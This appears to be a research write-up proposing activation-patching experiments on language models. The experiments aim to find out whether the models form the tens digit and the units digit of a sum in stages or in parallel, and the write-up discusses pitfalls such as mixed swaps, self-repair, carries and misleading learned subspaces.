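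The two variables should have equally common values, as well as the same number of them. Of the 5,050 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 99, 19% give a sum in the nineties and only 1% give a sum below 10, so the tens digit is easier to guess than the units digit. One solution is to use only the 81 sums from 11 to 99 that don't end in 0, with 12 problems for each, so that both digits have nine equally common values.

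Suppose the receiving prompt is 36+59=95 and the donor is 14+28=42. In both, the units digits add to more than 9, so both carry a 1. The researcher runs the donor, saves part of its vector at "=", and uses it to overwrite the same part of the vector in the receiving run.

| What the patch replaces | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 |
| Everything | 42 |
| Rough size only | 45 |
| Last digit only | 92 |

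In this pair, the predicted result is 45 whether the model stores the size as a tens digit or as a looser estimate such as "about 42", because 45 is also the number ending in 5 that is closest to 42. In other pairs, the predictions differ. If the receiving prompt is 34+57=91 and the donor is 19+29=48, moving the tens digit gives 41, while moving an estimate of "about 48" gives 51, the closest number ending in 1.

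### Finding where each digit forms

The search can start by patching the entire vector at each layer. If patching a layer changes nothing, that layer is a poor candidate for either digit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that when Llama 3.1 8B answers the calendar and clock questions, the amount to be added reaches the last token at layer 15, and the MLP at layer 18 combines it with the other input. If plain addition follows the same schedule, a rough size at "=" would have to form and be used within about three layers. It could also form at the token for the second number, so the search should cover that position too.

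The next step is to find the part of the vector that holds each digit, using distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. Its usual training target would bias this test. Rewarding the exact answer 45 favors directions that leave the last digit unchanged, so an intact last digit would be weak evidence about the model. A fairer target for the size is the total probability of all numbers from 40 to 49, and for the last digit, the total probability of all numbers ending in 2.

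A swap that moved the whole answer to 42 would also meet the size target, so the training set should include donors with the same tens digit as the receiving prompt, such as 44+48=92. Swapping the size should then leave the answer unchanged, so training penalizes directions that also carry the donor's last digit. Adding these donors doesn't favor either account, because the size stays the same.

The onset layer of each digit is the first layer at which the swap changes that digit in new problems clearly more often than a swap along random directions. The logit lens and probes can support this result, but the swap should determine the onset layer. In an arithmetic task described in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the output of the MLP at layer 29 points strongly toward the correct answer, yet setting it to zero leaves accuracy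 at 100%. Cacioli interprets the similar mismatch in number comparisons to mean that early layers hold size in a form that the comparison uses, while later layers hold it as part of a summary for predicting the next token.

### Replacing the size before the last digit forms

Suppose the size first appears at layer 16 and the last digit at layer 18. The deciding step is to replace the size with the donor's after layer 16, keep it replaced until the last digit has formed, and let the rest of the model run normally.

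If the model computes the two digits in parallel, the last digit is still 5 and the answer is 45. If it computes in stages, the later step receives a rough size from the wrong problem, and the last digit should no longer be 5. For example, one staged method is to round 59 up to 60 and subtract 1 at the end. Rounding the donor problem in the same way gives a rough answer of 14+30=44. If the patch moved that 44 into the receiving run, the model would still subtract 1 and answer 43, which has neither problem's last digit.

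The score should be the total probability of all numbers ending in 5, not just of 45. When researchers swapped the hundreds digit in Llama 3 8B, some probability went to numbers that were not mixtures of the two sums. Grouping the probability by last digit would show whether such answers still end in the correct digit.

The researcher should also check whether the last digit formed inside the network, because a later step could have garbled it. One way is to copy the values along the units directions from the altered run into a third problem, such as 23+48=71. If the answer becomes 75, the 5 had formed in the altered run despite the wrong size.

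Removing the size by mean ablation is a useful second version, but replacement is more informative because it predicts a particular wrong answer.

Then the researcher runs the reverse, replacing the last digit and checking the size. The staged and parallel accounts both predict 92, so this test can't distinguish them, but it would reveal a model that works from right to left and needs the last digit to get the size. It also checks the method, since if each swap disrupts the part of the answer it should leave intact, that suggests the swaps change more than intended.

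| Last digit after the size is replaced | Size after the last digit is replaced | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Still 5 (answer 45) | Still in the nineties (answer 92) | Parallel computation |
| Fails or changes, but not to the donor's 2 | Still in the nineties | Staged computation, with the size first |
| Still 5 | Fails or changes | The size depends on the last digit, perhaps through a carry |
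| Changes to the donor's 2 | Changes to the donor's forties | Mixed directions, or a single representation of the whole sum |
| No change, and the size doesn't change either | No change, and the last digit doesn't change either | The swaps missed the digits, or another part of the model replaced them |

Testing for sharpening requires one more measurement. Under sharpening, the size and the last digit should have the same onset layer, and swapping the size should not be possible at any earlier layer. Removing what later layers add should then leave 95 as the top-ranked answer. If the last digit forms before the size, or both form in the same MLP, the last digit can't have been computed from the size at that position.

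### When the swap mixes both digits

Published swaps usually affect digits other than the targeted one. In OLMo 2 7B, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the neurons for the units digit during addition. The intended answer, with only the units digit changed, gained 28 percentage points of probability, but the answer with only the hundreds digit changed also gained 11. In Llama 3 8B, the same kind of swap added 31 points to the intended answer and 11 to the answer in which the tens digit also changed.

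In the proposed test, mixing would produce 42 instead of the 45 expected from parallel computation. This could be mistaken for staged computation because the last digit has changed, but a donor with the same last digit as the receiving prompt can distinguish the two. With 17+28=45 as the donor, a mixed swap would replace a 5 with a 5, leaving the last digit unchanged. If the last digit is still wrong, mixing isn't the reason. The rounding method, for instance, would turn the donor's rough answer of 47 into 46.

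A second problem is how models store digits. Yan found that directions for the units digit in Llama 3 8B usually stop working when the tens digit changes. Replacing the rough size could therefore disrupt how later layers read the last digit, even if the model computed the two separately. Comparing replacements made before and after the last digit forms can help distinguish these explanations. Staged computation no longer needs the rough size once the last digit has formed, so the late replacement should do little harm. If it damages the last digit as much as the early one does, the way the model stores digits is the more likely cause.

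Path patching avoids much of this problem by sending the donor's size only to the components that produce the last digit. If the computation is parallel, the answer should stay at 95. If it is staged, the last digit should change, even though the output still receives the original size directly.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A learned swap can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described how this happens when a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that does but normally stays still. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a formula that explains it. To a first approximation, swapping along a direction d of length one changes the output by

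effect = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the donor's vector and the receiving one, and w shows how strongly the output responds to each part of the vector.

In a vector with only two entries, the donor might differ from the receiving prompt only in the first, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output responds only to the second, so w = (0, 1). Patching the entire vector doesn't change the output. But swapping only the component along the diagonal between the two axes changes it by 0.5, because the swap moves the second entry by 0.5 even though the donor and the receiving prompt have the same value there.

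Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such diagonals. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a single learned direction changed the output significantly more than patching the entire vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, patching the learned direction had an effect even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect. Their tasks were about language, such as grammatical agreement and sentiment, so the problem may be larger or smaller in arithmetic. In the proposed test, it could make the answer's size seem to emerge too early, falsely suggesting a rough stage.

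The best protection is to compare every learned swap with a patch of the entire vector at the same position. This comparison can be too strict, since a patch at "=" may fail only because later layers reread the original numbers from their own positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch that position together with one other part of the prompt and use whichever effect is larger. They found that training toward the effect of the whole-vector patch, instead of the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. Freezing attention removed 58% of the excess, because many learned directions work by changing how strongly later layers attend to the patched token.

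Patching also risks putting the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many kinds of intervention, and that a modified training loss reduces it. One check is to measure how far the patched vector is from normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this in Gemma 3 and compared the shift with one at the next token. The shifts were about equally large but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the result.

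Distance doesn't reveal every problem, though. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on all normal test prompts, so the researchers could tell exactly which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful patches that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to the nearest normal vector than the others, so distance was worse than chance at identifying them.

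A better check is to repeat the patched run while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same output. For an answer of 45, the limits would come from problems such as 17+28. If the answer disappears, the patch's effect probably depended on abnormal activity. In Liu and Chen's tests, this method scored 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some cases, but Liu and Chen consider this kind of pathway an open problem.

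### When other components compensate

Backup components could make staged computation look parallel. If the researcher removes the size and another component supplies it again, the last digit will still be correct even though it depends on the size. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

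Replacing the size with the donor's reveals some backups. If a component recalculated the size from 36 and 59, it would return the answer to the nineties, so an answer of 45 means the donor's size reached the output. The model could still have a second copy of the size that only the last-digit computation uses. To look for one, the researcher can exclude the directions already found, train a new swap on the rest of the vector, and repeat until no further swap changes the size.

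The strength of the patch also matters. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups often oppose the main signal all along rather than switching on in response to damage, and that removing the signal also removes their opposition. On a true-or-false task in four models, the contributions of 68 of 81 candidate directions changed roughly in a straight line as the researchers weakened the main signal. Setting a component to zero or to its average removes an uncontrolled amount of signal, which may differ between prompts.

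The same idea applies to sums. The researcher can move the size part of the way from the receiving prompt to the donor:

patched size = s + k(s′ − s)

with s for the original size signal, s′ for the donor's, and k at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the last digit is independent of the size, its accuracy should stay level throughout. If it depends on the size, accuracy should fall as k grows. A backup that switches on only after serious damage would produce a fall followed by a recovery, which a test at k = 1 alone would miss.

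### When carries link the digits

A donor without a carry would confuse the results. Suppose the last digit comes from 11+31=42 instead of 14+28=42. The answer should be 92 if only the digit moves, but 82 if the missing carry moves with it. An error of exactly 10 would therefore suggest that the carry had moved too, and matching the carries prevents this. No two digits add up to 19, so sums ending in 9 never have a carry from the units and can be paired only with other sums that don't have one.

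Mismatched pairs are still useful as a separate experiment. Besides testing the units neurons, Baeumel and colleagues took the tens neurons from 347+482=829, which carries a 1 into the hundreds, and moved them into 347+231=578. The probability of 528, which changes only the tens digit, rose much more than that of 628, which also includes the carry. This suggests that the carry reaches the hundreds digit mostly through something other than the tens neurons.

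Finding the carry and holding it fixed would be a cleaner test, but no one has done this convincingly. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests whether researchers can locate the carry in two-digit addition. In 17+25, for example, setting the carry to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, interventions using distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama 3.1, compared with 45% for patching the whole vector. In Gemma 2, the results were at chance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also failed to control carries with a learned subspace, but warns that this doesn't mean the carry is absent from the network.

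The carry could have a more complicated form than a set of straight directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on *MIB*, reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in general. But these methods are riskier, because earlier work cited by Liu and Chen shows that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

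### Parts that researchers have already tested

*Modular Arithmetic* reports the experiment closest to the crossed patch. Baeumel and colleagues measured all eight ways of mixing the digits of two three-digit sums, in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. But they replaced the chosen neurons in many layers at once, so the results don't show which digit formed first. The replacement would also have left intact any early estimate held outside those neurons.

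Zhou and colleagues' filters in GPT-2 XL and Anthropic's interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to a decisive test. Both disrupted the answer's size without harming its last digit, but neither could rule out every route from size to last digit. The main experiment still needed is to find the layers where the size and the last digit first appear in a single model, then replace the size between those layers.

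### Harder sums, multiplication and larger models

For sums of three-digit numbers, the hundreds digit can serve as the rough answer, and the tens and units digits can serve as two further levels of precision. The researcher would replace each digit before the next one forms and check the effect on the other two. Adding three numbers is a harder test because a carry can be 0, 1 or 2. It would also include the step where Wen and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-4B rounds an estimate of the carry, so staged computation may be more likely in that step than in the answer as a whole.

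Multiplication needs different pairs, because the crossed answer might be a number the model has rarely encountered as a product, and the model could avoid it for that reason alone. Using 6×7=42 as the receiving problem and 5×7=35 as the donor avoids this, since replacing the size gives 32 and replacing the last digit gives 45, both in the ordinary times table. The last digits also need balancing, since 27 of the 100 possible pairs of digits have a product ending in 0. Learned swaps may also need more directions for multiplication. Naganna and colleagues found that, as they kept more of the shared neurons, multiplication and division recovered more gradually than addition and subtraction.

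Many newer models write one digit at a time, so a single pass may never contain the whole answer. In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons sensitive to the units digits when the model was about to write the hundreds digit of a sum.

For two-digit answers, however, the test could still work. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B just before it wrote the first digit. At layer 43 of 48, they identified 9 directions that the output step uses to choose the current digit and 13 that it can't read. They then swapped the values along those 13 directions between problems whose answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, and the second digit changed to the other answer's in 77.6% of cases. The model had therefore stored the second digit before writing the first. They tested this swap at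 only one layer, so the order in which the digits formed is unknown.

The form of the signal also differs between models. The 11 directions most closely aligned with waves accounted for 84% of the effect of swapping the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Looking only for long and short waves in Gemma would therefore miss most of what controls the answer.

Comparisons across model sizes need a common scale for the strength of a patch. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, pushed activations toward concepts such as "Paris" in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. With a fixed layer and raw strength, larger models in one family seemed easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant when they set the strength as a fraction of the vector's normal length and chose the layer on separate examples. For the graded size patches,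 the difference between the donor problem and the original is a natural unit of strength, but researchers would still have to choose the layers separately for each model.
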